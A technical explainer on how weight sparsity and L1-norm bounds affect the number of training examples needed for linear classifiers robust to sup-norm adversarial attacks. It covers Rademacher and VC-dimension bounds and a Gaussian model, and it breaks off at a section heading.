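# Weight sparsity and the sample cost of learning classifiers robust to sup-norm attacks

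## Sup-norm attacks, robust error and the meanings of sparsity

An adversarial example is an input to which someone has deliberately made a small change so that a machine-learning classifier mislabels it. The change can be too small for a person to notice. Researchers have found such examples for spam filters, malware detectors, image classifiers and voice recognition. A classifier that resists them is called robust.

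Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that for two simple Gaussian classes a robust classifier needs more training examples than an ordinary one, by a factor that grows roughly as the square root of the number of input coordinates. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, showed that for linear classifiers the attack's contribution to one standard generalization guarantee does not grow with the number of coordinates if the weights have a bounded L1 norm, meaning that their absolute values sum to no more than a fixed amount. Statisticians use L1 bounds to obtain sparse weights, which have many zeros. Together, the two results suggest that sparse models might need less data to become robust, but this inference depends on several definitions and can fail at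 more than one of them.

### A linear score under attack

An input x is a vector of d numbers, and its label y is +1 or −1. A linear classifier has one weight per coordinate, computes the score w·x = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ, and outputs the score's sign. The product y(w·x) is positive exactly when the classifier is right, and its absolute value is the score's distance from zero, where the prediction flips.

In a sup-norm (or L-infinity) attack, the attacker replaces x with x + δ, where no entry of δ exceeds the attack size ε in absolute value. The limit applies to each coordinate separately, so the attacker may change all of them at once. On a grey-scale image with pixel values between 0 and 1, ε = 0.1 lets the attacker lighten or darken every pixel by a tenth of the full range. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, motivated the limit by noting that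 an 8-bit image discards differences below 1/255 of the range, so a sensible classifier should not react to them. Other attacks limit the Euclidean length of δ instead. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the norm and the radius (here ε) part of the robustness specification, and a claim of robustness that omits either is incomplete.

Two lines give the worst that a sup-norm attacker can do to a linear score:

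y(w·(x + δ)) = y(w·x) + Σᵢ y wᵢδᵢ

Σᵢ y wᵢδᵢ ≥ −ε Σᵢ |wᵢ| = −ε‖w‖₁, with equality when δᵢ = −yε·sign(wᵢ)

The attack therefore lowers the score in favour of the correct class by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the L1 norm of the weights. The remaining score, y(w·x) − ε‖w‖₁, is the robust margin. The attacker needs only the label and the signs of the weights, so the same worst-case perturbation works for every example of a class. *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, 2020) uses the general version, in which the dual norm of the weights replaces the L1 norm. The dual norm is the largest change in score that an attack of size 1 can cause. It is the Euclidean length of w for a Euclidean attack and the L1 norm for a sup-norm attack.

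The identity also shows that a correct prediction stays correct under every allowed attack exactly when y(w·x) > ε‖w‖₁, so no attack smaller than y(w·x)/‖w‖₁ changes the prediction. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) proves this certificate for a linear classifier applied to a linear projection of the input.

How much an attack lowers the score depends on the shape of w. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has images of 28 × 28 pixels, so d = 784. Let w have Euclidean length 1. If it spreads evenly over all pixels, each weight is 1/28 in absolute value and the L1 norm is 784/28 = 28, so an attack with ε = 0.1 lowers the score by 2.8. If w has a single nonzero weight, its L1 norm is 1 and the same attack lowers the score by only 0.1. When a coin toss decides whether each pixel goes up or down by 0.1, the score changes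 with a standard deviation of 0.1 for both vectors, so the evenly spread vector is more vulnerable only to coordinated changes. Goodfellow and colleagues measured the damage on logistic regression, a linear model, trained to tell 3s from 7s. Its error rose from 1.6% on clean images to 99% at ε = 0.25.

The even vector can still be the better choice despite its loss of 2.8, because the two vectors start from different scores. Suppose the classes differ a little everywhere, so that yx averages 0.2 in every coordinate. The even vector, with all weights positive, then has an average score of 28 × 0.2 = 5.6 and keeps 2.8 under attack. The single weight has an average score of 0.2 and keeps 0.1. Independent noise of equal size in each pixel adds the same spread to both scores, so the dense classifier is much safer here. If the classes differ in only one pixel, the even vector's average score is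 1/28 of the average yx in that pixel, and the attack still lowers it by 2.8.

### Robust error, the gap and the number of examples

The robust error of a classifier is the probability that, for a fresh example (x, y), some input within ε of x in every coordinate gets a label other than y. Setting ε = 0 gives the ordinary error. For a linear classifier with weight vector w, the robust error is the probability that y(w·x) ≤ ε‖w‖₁.

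This definition assumes that y is still the right label after the attack. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025) question that assumption in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*. They distinguish consistent attacks, which leave the true classifier's score unchanged, from inconsistent ones, which change it. When the true classifier is linear, a consistent attack must be orthogonal to its weights, so no consistent attack can succeed if the learned weights point in exactly the true direction. The standard robust error can still be well above zero in that case, because it counts every input close to the true boundary. Part of this error may therefore remain however much data is used. The sample-size results of Schmidt and colleagues and of Yin and colleagues use the standard definition, and "robust error" has that meaning from here on.

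Adversarial training is the usual way to lower robust error. It minimizes the average of the largest loss that any allowed attack could produce on each training example, whereas ordinary training minimizes the average loss on the examples themselves. Finding that largest loss takes too much computation for a neural network, so practitioners approximate it with a few gradient steps on the input. For a linear classifier, the identity above gives it directly as the loss at the robust margin.

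A classifier can have low robust error on its training set and higher robust error on new data. The robust generalization gap is the robust error on new data minus the robust error on the training data. Yin and colleagues described a 2018 case in which a residual network trained adversarially on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, reached about 96% robust accuracy on its training images and 47% on test images. On MNIST, Schmidt and colleagues found a small gap at around 90% robust accuracy, so the size of the gap depends heavily on the data.

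Sample complexity is the number of training examples that a method needs to reach a stated error with high probability. In the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, one example is enough for an ordinary error of 1%, but a robust error of 1% against an attack of fixed size takes on the order of √d examples. A small gap between training and test error is a much weaker result than a low error. For example, a classifier that always answers +1 has almost no gap on any large sample, and no attack can change its answer, but its robust error is 50% when the classes are equally common.

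### Fitting random signs

Rademacher complexity, the tool behind the L1 result, measures how well a class of functions can fit pure noise. For functions f in a class F and a sample z₁, …, zₙ it is

Rad(F) = (1/n) · E( sup over f in F of Σᵢ σᵢ f(zᵢ) ),

where each σᵢ is +1 or −1 by a fair coin toss and E averages over the tosses. In words: toss a coin for every training example, search the class for the function whose outputs best match the tosses, record the match, and repeat. A class with a single function scores zero, since there is nothing to search. A class of ±1-valued functions that can reproduce any pattern of signs scores 1. Between these extremes, take just two functions, f and −f, both with outputs ±1. On two examples their complexity is 1/2, because half of all tosses agree fully with one of the two functions and the other half match neither better than one right and one wrong.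 On 100 examples it is about 0.08. A class that fits noise well can also fit a training set by luck, and then a good training result is weak evidence about new data.

The adversarial Rademacher complexity is the same quantity for the worst-case scores. For linear classifiers one replaces f(z) with y(w·x) − ε‖w‖₁. The theorem that Yin and colleagues build on turns it into a guarantee. Let the loss lie between 0 and 1, and choose a failure probability η. Then with probability at least 1 − η, for every classifier in the class at once,

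robust risk ≤ robust training risk + 2·Rad(worst-case losses) + 3√(log(2/η)/(2n)).

"Risk" here means average loss. It is an upper bound on the robust error rate if the loss is nonnegative and equals 1 whenever the robust margin is zero or negative. The ramp loss meets these conditions. It is 1 up to a margin of zero, then falls linearly to 0 at a chosen margin γ. Because it falls at a rate of 1/γ, the complexity of the losses is at most 1/γ times the complexity of the worst-case scores.

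The last term of the bound depends on neither the dimension nor the attack. With η = 0.05 it is about 0.13 for 1,000 examples and 0.017 for the 60,000 training images of MNIST. The dimension d, the attack size ε and the weights enter through the Rademacher term. That term typically shrinks as C/√n for some constant C, so keeping it below a fixed level takes a number of examples proportional to C². Yin and colleagues also point to a matching lower bound, which means that the Rademacher complexity gives the right order for the largest generalization gap in the class. The classifier that training returns may have a far smaller gap, so a large Rademacher complexity does not prove that a particular model will generalize badly.

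### Four properties that share a name

**Exact sparsity** means that most entries of w are zero, and it is measured by counting the nonzero entries. Lopes (2012), in *Estimating Unknown Sparsity in Compressed Sensing*, objects that this count is unstable, because adding a tiny amount to every zero entry raises it to d while barely changing the vector.

**A bounded L1 norm** limits the sum of absolute values, ‖w‖₁ ≤ W, but does not require any entry to be zero. With W = 1, the vector (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) satisfies the bound with no zero entries, while (3, 0, 0, 0) has three zeros and violates it. The bound is associated with sparsity because, as *Statistical physics and approximate message-passing algorithms for sparse linear estimation problems* (2015) explains, the set of vectors with bounded L1 norm has sharp corners on the coordinate axes, and an optimizer that pushes against the boundary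 tends to stop at a corner or an edge, where some entries are zero. How often this happens depends on the data and the loss.

An L1 bound also depends on the scale of the weights. Dividing all weights by 100 divides the L1 norm by 100 but leaves every prediction unchanged. The robust error is also unchanged, because both sides of y(w·x) > ε‖w‖₁ shrink by the same factor. The bound therefore restricts a linear classifier only when something else fixes the scale, such as the margin γ in the ramp loss, and the L1 norm matters only relative to that margin.

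**Effective sparsity** removes the scale by taking a ratio of norms, s(w) = ‖w‖₁²/‖w‖₂², where ‖w‖₂ is the Euclidean length. Lopes, who calls it numerical sparsity, shows that it always lies between 1 and d and never exceeds the number of nonzero entries; it equals that number when all nonzero entries have the same magnitude. For weights of length 1, the score lost to a sup-norm attack is ε√s(w), which ties this sense of sparsity directly to the attack. (Some statisticians use "effective sparsity" for a different quantity that depends on correlations in the data, as *Weakly decomposable regularization penalties and structured sparsity* (2012) does.)

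Four weight vectors with d = 784 show how far the measures can diverge:

| Weights | Nonzero entries | L1 norm | Effective sparsity | Score lost at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal to 1/28 | 784 | 28 | 784 | 2.8 |
| All equal to 1/784 | 784 | 1 | 784 | 0.1 |
| A single 1, the rest zero | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| A single 1, the rest 0.001 | 784 | 1.78 | 3.2 | 0.18 |

The second row is the first divided by 28, so its loss and its score shrink by the same factor. The last row shows that a vector can be nearly sparse in one norm and not in another. Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, measure how compressible a vector is by the share of its norm that lies outside its k largest entries. With k = 1, the 783 tiny weights hold about 3% of the Euclidean length but 44% of the L1 norm, and so account for 44% of the damage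 that a sup-norm attacker can do. In neural networks, the location of the zeros also matters. The same researchers find that concentrating weight in a few whole neurons can make a network easier to attack.

**A sparse data-generating direction** is a property of the data, not the model, so a learner can exploit it where it holds but cannot impose it. In the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, each class scatters around a mean vector, +θ or −θ. If θ has few nonzero entries, only those coordinates carry information about the label. This sparsity also helps when there is no attacker. Lopes cites the standard result that recovering a signal with k nonzero entries out of d takes roughly k·log(d/k) random linear measurements, which for k = 10 and d = 784 is about 44, up to a constant. A sample saving on such data may therefore have nothing to do with robustness.

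The three properties of the weights are constraints that a designer can impose, and each shrinks the class of classifiers available to training. Shrinking the class cannot raise the Rademacher term, because a smaller class fits random signs no better, but it may raise the lowest attainable training risk and cannot lower it. Setting W = 0, for example, makes the complexity zero but also makes every score zero. The question for each constraint is therefore whether it reduces the number of examples needed to reach a stated robust error, and whether it does so without raising the error itself.

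## Why an L1 bound removes the dimension factor for linear classifiers

A designer who limits the weights of a linear classifier must choose a norm in which to measure them. Let the limit be ‖w‖ₚ ≤ W, where ‖w‖ₚ = (Σᵢ |wᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p) is the Lp norm. It is the L1 norm for p = 1, the Euclidean length for p = 2 and the largest absolute entry for p = ∞. Write Rad(0) for the ordinary Rademacher complexity of this class on n training examples, and Rad(ε) for its complexity under a sup-norm attack of size ε. The main theorem of Yin and colleagues places Rad(ε) between two expressions:

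max( Rad(0), c·εW·d^(1/q)/√n ) ≤ Rad(ε) ≤ Rad(0) + εW·d^(1/q)/√n

Here q satisfies 1/p + 1/q = 1, and c is a constant between 0 and 1 that depends on neither the data nor the dimension. The larger of two numbers is at least half their sum, so the two sides differ by at most a constant factor.

The dimension enters as d^(1/q), which equals d^(1−1/p). For an input with 3,072 coordinates, this factor is 3,072 at p = ∞, 55.4 at p = 2, 14.5 at p = 1.5, 2.1 at p = 1.1 and exactly 1 at p = 1. Only p = 1 removes the power of d, and the lower bound shows that no proof can remove it for any other p.

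The attack term depends only on ε, W, d and n, so it is the same size whether the data are easy to classify robustly or no robust classifier exists for them.

### One number added to every score

The proof starts from the identity for linear scores: a sup-norm attack lowers the score in favour of the correct class by ε‖w‖₁, and this amount is the same for every example. To fit a given set of coin tosses σ₁, …, σₙ, the class looks for the w that maximizes

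Σᵢ σᵢ( yᵢ(w·xᵢ) − ε‖w‖₁ ) = w·u − εv‖w‖₁, where u = Σᵢ σᵢyᵢxᵢ and v = Σᵢ σᵢ.

The number v is the count of +1 tosses minus the count of −1 tosses, and the attack enters the calculation only through v. The attack therefore gives the class one more way to fit noise. When most tosses are −1, lower scores match them better, and under attack, weights with a large L1 norm lower all the scores at once.

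The upper bound holds because the maximum of a sum is at most the sum of the separate maxima. The first term, the maximum of w·u, equals Rad(0) when averaged over the tosses and divided by n. The labels drop out because σᵢyᵢ is also a fair coin toss. The second term is the maximum of −εv‖w‖₁. If v is positive or zero, this maximum is 0, reached at w = 0. If v is negative, it is ε|v| times the largest L1 norm that the constraint allows. Positive and negative values of v are equally likely, so the second term averages to half of ε·E|v|·max‖w‖₁.

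The dimension appears only in max‖w‖₁. Under the constraint ‖w‖ₚ ≤ W, the L1 norm is largest when all d entries have the same magnitude, W/d^(1/p), which gives ‖w‖₁ = W·d^(1−1/p) = W·d^(1/q). When p = 1, the constraint limits the L1 norm to W for any d.

The last quantity to bound is E|v|, the average gap between the numbers of heads and tails in n coin tosses. Khintchine's inequality places it between √(n/2) and √n. With four tosses, for example, |v| is 4 in two of the sixteen outcomes, 2 in eight and 0 in six, so E|v| = 1.5, which is between 1.41 and 2. Dividing by n bounds the attack term by εW·d^(1/q)/(2√n). Awasthi and colleagues obtain this constant of 1/2, while Yin and colleagues use a looser inequality and get a bound twice as large.

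The lower bound uses symmetry. Flipping every coin changes no average, but it turns u into −u and v into −v. Replacing w by −w is also harmless, because the constraint allows it and the L1 norm stays the same. Three expressions therefore have the same average maximum, n·Rad(ε):

w·u − εv‖w‖₁, −w·u + εv‖w‖₁ and w·u + εv‖w‖₁.

The sum of two maxima is at least the maximum of the sum. Averaging w·u − εv‖w‖₁ with w·u + εv‖w‖₁ cancels the attack term and leaves w·u, so Rad(ε) ≥ Rad(0). Averaging −w·u + εv‖w‖₁ with w·u + εv‖w‖₁ cancels the data term and leaves εv‖w‖₁, whose maximum has expected value at least εW·d^(1/q)·√(n/2)/2. The constant c can therefore be 1/(2√2), about 0.35.

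This argument is from Awasthi and colleagues. It is safer than the original by Yin and colleagues, who derive their lower bound from a formula that they state as an equality but that can exceed the true value. For example, in one dimension with u = 1 and εv = 2, the maximum of w·u − εv|w| over |w| ≤ W is 0, attained at w = 0, but their formula gives W. Their theorem is still correct, because the symmetry proof does not need the formula.

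### Matching the constraint to the attack

Awasthi and colleagues prove the same pair of bounds for an attacker who may move the input by any δ with ‖δ‖ᵣ ≤ ε, for any r ≥ 1. The score then falls by ε times the dual norm of the weights, which is the norm with exponent r′, where 1/r + 1/r′ = 1. The proof runs as before with this norm in place of the L1 norm, and the only new calculation is how large the dual norm can be when ‖w‖ₚ ≤ 1. The answer is

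max( d^(1−1/r−1/p), 1 ).

If p is larger than r′, a vector with equal entries attains the maximum, and the power of d appears. If p is at most r′, the dual norm never exceeds the Lp norm, and a vector with a single nonzero entry attains the maximum of 1. So the power of d disappears exactly when 1/r + 1/p ≥ 1. The table gives the factor for the three common attacks.

| Attack limited in | L1 constraint on w | L2 constraint on w | L∞ constraint on w |
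|---|---|---|---|
| sup-norm (r = ∞) | 1 | √d | d |
| Euclidean length (r = 2) | 1 | 1 | √d |
| L1 norm (r = 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under a sup-norm attack, only p = 1 satisfies the rule. Under a Euclidean attack, every p from 1 to 2 satisfies it, and p = 2 allows the most classifiers for a given W. An L2 penalty therefore avoids the dimension factor here, and this theorem gives no reason to prefer sparse weights against Euclidean attacks. Awasthi and colleagues suggest that the right penalty against an attack in any norm may be the dual of that norm, but they leave this for later work.

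A bound listed as dimension-free in the table can still depend on a power of d through the attack size. A sup-norm attack of size ε can change all d coordinates by ε at once, which gives a change of Euclidean length ε√d. A Euclidean attacker therefore needs a budget of ε√d to make every change available to the sup-norm attacker. Under an L2 constraint on the weights, the Euclidean bound with this budget equals the sup-norm bound, including its factor of √d.

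### What "dimension-free" leaves out

The absence of d describes the attack's own term. The guarantee also contains Rad(0), and for p = 1 the standard bound, which Awasthi and colleagues reproduce, is

Rad(0) ≤ W·B·√(2 log(2d)/n),

where B is the largest absolute entry of any training input. The logarithm comes from the corners of the L1 constraint. A linear function reaches its maximum over ‖w‖₁ ≤ W at a corner, where a single coordinate carries the whole weight, with a plus or a minus sign. There are 2d corners. The class therefore fits coin tosses by picking the best of 2d single-coordinate predictors, and a result called Massart's lemma bounds how much luck the best of N such candidates can have by a factor of √(2 log N). That factor is 3.8 for d = 784, 4.2 for d = 3,072 and 5.4 for a million coordinates.

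Together with the ramp loss at margin γ, the two terms give a complete guarantee. With probability at least 1 − η, every classifier with ‖w‖₁ ≤ W satisfies

robust error ≤ average ramp loss on the training set + (2W/(γ√n))·( B√(2 log(2d)) + ε/2 ) + 3√(log(2/η)/(2n)).

In the middle term, the attack adds ε/2 to a quantity several times B. So for fixed W and γ, any attack smaller than the inputs barely changes the bound.

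However, removing the dimension factor this way assumes that W stays fixed as d grows. A classifier with Euclidean norm 1 and evenly spread weights has an L1 norm of √d, so an L1 constraint that allows it needs W ≥ √d, which brings the √d factor back into the bound. Whether a good robust classifier has to be that dense depends on the data.

The advantage of p = 1 also fades gradually as p increases. For d = 3,072, the size of a small photograph, and inputs with entries of at most 1, the improved bound that Awasthi and colleagues prove for p > 1 gives an ordinary term of about 4.3·W/√n at p = 1.1, compared with 4.2·W/√n at p = 1. The attack factor at p = 1.1 is 2.1. A constraint slightly weaker than L1 therefore worsens the bound only a little at this size, although the attack factor grows as a power of d and would eventually dominate.

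### An image-sized example

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, so d = 3,072. A common attack size for it is ε = 8/255, or about 0.031 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. With W = 1 and Yin and colleagues' constant, the attack term is 0.031 × 55.4/223.6, or about 0.0078, under the L2 constraint (p = 2) and 0.031/223.6, or about 0.00014, under the L1 constraint (p = 1). Awasthi and colleagues' constant halves both terms. With Yin and colleagues' constant, reducing the attack term to 0.001 would take about 3 million examples under the L2 constraint and about 1,000 under the L1 constraint.

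The ratio between those two counts is d, whereas in Schmidt and colleagues' Gaussian model the ratio grows only as √d. In the bound of Yin and colleagues, √d multiplies a complexity that falls as 1/√n, so the number of examples must grow as d to offset the √d. Their bound covers every distribution and every classifier in the class, while the Gaussian model is one particular distribution.

The ordinary terms are larger. If we know only that each entry of an input is at most 1 in absolute value, the input can have Euclidean length √d, and the bound on Rad(0) for p = 2 is W√(d/n).

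| Upper bounds for d = 3,072, n = 50,000, ε = 8/255 | L2 constraint, W = 1 | L1 constraint, W = 1 | L1 constraint, W = 55.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack term | 0.0078 | 0.00014 | 0.0078 |
| Ordinary term | 0.248 | 0.019 | 1.04 |

Under the L2 constraint (p = 2), the ordinary term also contains √d, but only through the norm of the data, so Yin and colleagues are correct that Rad(0) has no explicit dimension dependence. The attack term divided by the bound on the ordinary term equals ε divided by the root-mean-square size of an input entry. The attack term is therefore larger only if ε exceeds that size. It can outgrow the ordinary term as d increases only if entries shrink while ε stays fixed, as happens when someone rescales every input to a fixed Euclidean length.

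Moving from the L2 column to the L1 column with W = 1 lowers the ordinary term by 0.23 and the attack term by less than 0.008. By these bounds, the L1 constraint would help nearly as much on such data without an attacker.

The L2 column with W = 1 describes a richer class than the L1 column with W = 1. It admits dense vectors with L1 norms as high as 55.4, all of which the L1 constraint excludes. In the last column, the L1 constraint is loose enough to admit them. The attack term then returns to its L2 value, and the ordinary term becomes four times as large as under the L2 constraint, too large to give a useful guarantee. The L1 bound gives a smaller total than the L2 bound as long as its W stays below about 13.6, which for weights of Euclidean length 1 is an effective sparsity of about 185 out of 3,072.

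Neither column includes the attack's effect on the training loss. An attack of this size lowers the score of a dense classifier with Euclidean norm 1 by up to 1.74, and the score of a classifier with L1 norm 1 by 0.031. The dense classifier can still have the larger robust margin if many pixels carry label information.

### More than two classes

With K classes, a linear classifier has one weight vector per class and predicts the class with the highest score. Let a be the weights of the correct class and b those of a rival. The attacker has to raise the rival's score above the correct class's, so the robust margin against this rival is (a − b)·x − ε‖a − b‖₁, and the overall robust margin is the smallest over all rivals. If a and b give a pixel the same weight, the two terms cancel, and changing that pixel doesn't help the attacker against this rival.

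Yin and colleagues prove a guarantee for this case in which every class's weights satisfy ‖w‖ₚ ≤ W. Its attack term is

(2WK/γ) · ε√K·d^(1/q)/√n,

so the dimension factor is the one from the two-class theorem, and p = 1 removes it again. The attack term grows with the number of classes as K√K, while the corresponding bound without an attack grows as K. For ten classes the two factors are 31.6 and 10. In the CIFAR-10 example, with W = 1, the attack term becomes 0.49/γ under the L2 constraint and 0.009/γ under the L1 constraint.

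Both factors come from steps in the proof. The worst-case loss is a maximum over K possible classes, and the proof replaces this maximum with a sum, which introduces a factor of K. It then treats the examples of each class separately. A class with m examples contributes an imbalance of about √m, and the K contributions add up to at most √(Kn), which they reach when the classes are equal in size. This introduces another factor of √K.

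This theorem has no matching lower bound, so the K√K factor may come more from the proof technique than from the problem. Without attacks, the dependence on K fell from linear to square-root to logarithmic as proofs improved, according to the survey of earlier work in *A Generalization Error Bound for Multi-class Domain Generalization* (2019). Results under attack are mixed. *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning* (2018) gives a multi-class bound with no explicit dependence on K and notes that Khim and Loh's method has an extra factor of K. *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) also avoids the multiplicative factor, although K can still enter through the size and norm of the last layer. The bound in *Robust optimization for adversarial learning with finite sample complexity guarantees* (2024) is again linear in K.

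### The tests on MNIST

Yin and colleagues tested their predictions with ten-class linear classifiers on MNIST. They trained each classifier on only 1,000 images to make the generalization gap easy to see, and they repeated every setting ten times with newly drawn images. In training, they minimized the average worst-case loss on these images plus λ times the sum of the absolute values of all weights.

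The gap between robust training and test performance fell as λ rose, which agrees with the theorem. But the plots show only the gap, and a penalty can shrink it by raising the training error. The experiment also used 1,000 images throughout, so it does not measure how the penalty changes the number of images needed to reach a given robust error. It did not include an L2 penalty, which would also have shrunk the weights, so it cannot show whether the L1 norm in particular was responsible.

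To test the effect of dimension, Yin and colleagues set λ = 0 and compared three versions of the data, with 196, 784 and 3,136 pixels. The enlarged version replaces each pixel of value a with a 2 × 2 patch of pixels of value a/2. The reduced version replaces each 2 × 2 patch with one pixel, whose value is the square root of the sum of the four squared values. Both changes preserve the Euclidean length of every image, which Yin and colleagues consider necessary for a fair comparison. The robust generalization gap grew with the number of pixels.

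This design changes the dimension and the relative strength of the attack together. Each original pixel with value a becomes a patch of four pixels with value a/2, while ε stays the same. Four weights v₁, …, v₄ on a patch produce the score (a/2)(v₁ + … + v₄), which a single weight w = (v₁ + … + v₄)/2 would produce on the original pixel. The attack can reduce the classifier's margin on the patch by ε(|v₁| + … + |v₄|), which is at least 2ε|w| and equals 2ε|w| when the four weights share a sign. Training a linear classifier on the enlarged images at attack size ε is therefore the same problem as training it on the original images at attack size 2ε. This is consistent with the theorem, where going from 784 to 3,136 pixels doubles √d and so has the same effect on the attack term as doubling ε. The larger gap at 3,136 pixels confirms the bound, but a stronger attack on the original digits would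 have confirmed it equally well.

An L1 constraint with a fixed W would have kept the attack term constant, but it would not have undone the change. Reproducing the original scores on the enlarged images takes weights with twice the L1 norm, so with W fixed, every attainable score would halve and the training loss would rise.

### Why the VC dimension gives a different answer

A second approach in learning theory measures a class of classifiers by its VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers with an offset, which output the sign of a·x − b, the VC dimension is d + 1. Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018) extended VC dimension to attacks in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*. They count a classifier as wrong on a labelled point if its original prediction is wrong or if any allowed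 change to the point alters that prediction. The adversarial VC dimension is the largest number of labelled points on which the class can produce every pattern of right and wrong. They prove that it is still d + 1 for linear classifiers under an attack of any size in any Lp norm.

The attack does not change the bound of d + 1 on how many labelled points can allow every pattern of right and wrong answers. Scale a so that the attack can change a·x by at most 1. A point is then right under attack if its signed distance y(a·x − b) exceeds 1, whereas without an attack the distance need only exceed 0. Take any d + 2 labelled points. Their signed distances are linear in the d + 1 numbers that make up a and b, so there are fixed coefficients λᵢ, not all zero, for which the sum of λᵢ times the distances is 0 for every classifier. Let P be the sum of the positive coefficients and N the sum of the absolute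 values of the negative ones. If some classifier is right on exactly the points with positive coefficients, their terms sum to more than P and the other terms sum to at least −N. The total is 0, so P < N. If another classifier is right on exactly the points with negative coefficients, the same reasoning gives N < P. These contradict each other, so no set of d + 2 points allows every pattern, whether the threshold is 0 or 1.

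From the VC dimension Cullina and colleagues derive a sample size. To come within t of the best robust error in the class with probability 1 − η, it is enough to have

C·( D log(D/t) + log(1/η) )/t²

examples, where D is the adversarial VC dimension and C is a universal constant. With d = 3,072 and t = 0.1 this is about 3.2 million times C, with or without an attacker. A bound that already allows roughly d examples for the worst possible distribution has room for the √d examples that Schmidt and colleagues found necessary on Gaussian data, so the two results do not contradict each other. Yin and colleagues add that VC bounds usually depend on the number of parameters and Rademacher bounds on the norms of the weights and the data, so the Rademacher bounds are often tighter.

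The sample size of Cullina and colleagues is also only enough to bring a learner within t of the best linear classifier's robust error. That error may itself be high, and a stronger attacker can only raise it. The adversarial and ordinary VC dimensions are equal for linear classifiers, but not in general. Cullina and colleagues construct some classes whose adversarial VC dimension is arbitrarily larger than the ordinary one, and others for which it is arbitrarily smaller.

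## Gaussian classes with dense and sparse means

Unlike the bounds above, the √d result of Schmidt and colleagues concerns one particular distribution. The label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input x is yθ plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate. From here on, σ without a subscript means this noise level, not a coin toss. The mean vector θ has Euclidean length √d, so its coordinates have a typical size of 1, and σ may be as large as a constant times d^(1/4). When d is large, the noise in each coordinate can be much larger than the coordinate's mean. The classes are still easy to tell apart, because a classifier can combine weak evidence from many coordinates.

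### One example for ordinary error, about √d for robust error

For a linear classifier with weights w, the score in favour of the correct class is Gaussian with mean w·θ and standard deviation σ‖w‖₂. A sup-norm attack lowers this score by ε‖w‖₁, so

robust error = Φ( −(w·θ − ε‖w‖₁) / (σ‖w‖₂) ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. The numerator, w·θ − ε‖w‖₁, is the average robust margin. When it is zero, the robust error is 50%.

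The simplest way to choose w is to flip the sign of every training input from the negative class and average all the inputs. This sample mean equals θ plus noise of standard deviation σ/√n in each coordinate.

With a single example, the noise has standard deviation σ, but w·θ stays close to d because positive and negative errors in different coordinates cancel. The length of w is about σ√d, so without an attack the ratio inside Φ is about d/(σ·σ√d) = √d/σ². If σ = c·d^(1/4), the ratio is 1/c² in any dimension, and the ordinary error is under 1% for any c below about 0.65.

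The L1 norm adds absolute values, so errors in different coordinates cannot cancel. The average absolute value of a standard normal variable is √(2/π), or about 0.8, so ‖w‖₁ is about 0.8σd. The average robust margin is then negative once ε exceeds about 1.25/σ, which is 0.125 for d = 10,000 and σ = 10. If every coordinate of θ is 1 and the weights are θ itself, the average robust margin stays positive up to ε = 1. So the weakness comes from estimation noise, which is spread over all 10,000 coordinates, and the attacker can exploit the noise in each one.

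Averaging n examples shrinks the noise by a factor of √n. To keep 0.8εσd/√n well below d, n must be at least of order ε²σ², which is ε²√d when σ is of order d^(1/4). Schmidt and colleagues proved that the sample mean reaches a robust error of 1% with one example if ε is at most d^(−1/4)/4, and with a constant times ε²√d examples for larger ε up to 1/4.

They also proved that no learning algorithm, linear or not, can do much better. If n is below a constant times ε²√d/log d, the expected robust error is at least (1 − 1/d)/2, which is almost the error of a classifier that ignores its input. In the proof, the coordinates of θ are independent standard normal variables. After n examples, the learner's best estimate of θ is z, the sample mean shrunk towards zero. Given the training data, a new positive example is Gaussian around z and a new negative example is Gaussian around −z, with the same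 spread. If no entry of z exceeds ε in absolute value, the attacker can subtract z from every positive example and add it to every negative one. Both classes then have the same distribution, centred on zero, so any classifier's error rates on the two classes add up to at least 1.

The attacker needs the training data but not the classifier. When there are few examples, the data contain little information about any single coordinate, so the entries of z are small and the attack works. Each entry has standard deviation √(n/(σ² + n)), and the robust error is at least half the probability that all d entries are below ε.

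For d = 10,000, σ = 10 and ε = 0.5, this lower bound is 49.7% at n = 1, although one example gives an ordinary error of about 16%. At n = 2 the bound is only 1.4%. If all coordinates of θ equal 1, the sample mean needs about 70 examples for a robust error of 1%, so at this size the bound doesn't explain most of the examples needed. The bound grows with dimension, and for d = 10⁸ and σ = 100 it is still 25% at about 75 examples.

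*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) extends the lower bound to inputs that a nonlinear function, such as a neural network, produces from a Gaussian sample. It also shows that most of the √d examples need no labels. A first classifier, trained on a constant number of labelled examples, labels about ε²√d·log d unlabelled ones, and a second classifier trained on those reaches a robust error of 1%. The unlabelled data may come from a somewhat different distribution, as long as its class means are close enough to the original ones.

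Schmidt and colleagues found a similar pattern on real images. They trained networks on subsets of SVHN, a dataset of more than 600,000 photographs of house-number digits, and recorded the best accuracy across all training settings for each subset size. Ordinary accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did.

### Why the L1 bound also gives about √d

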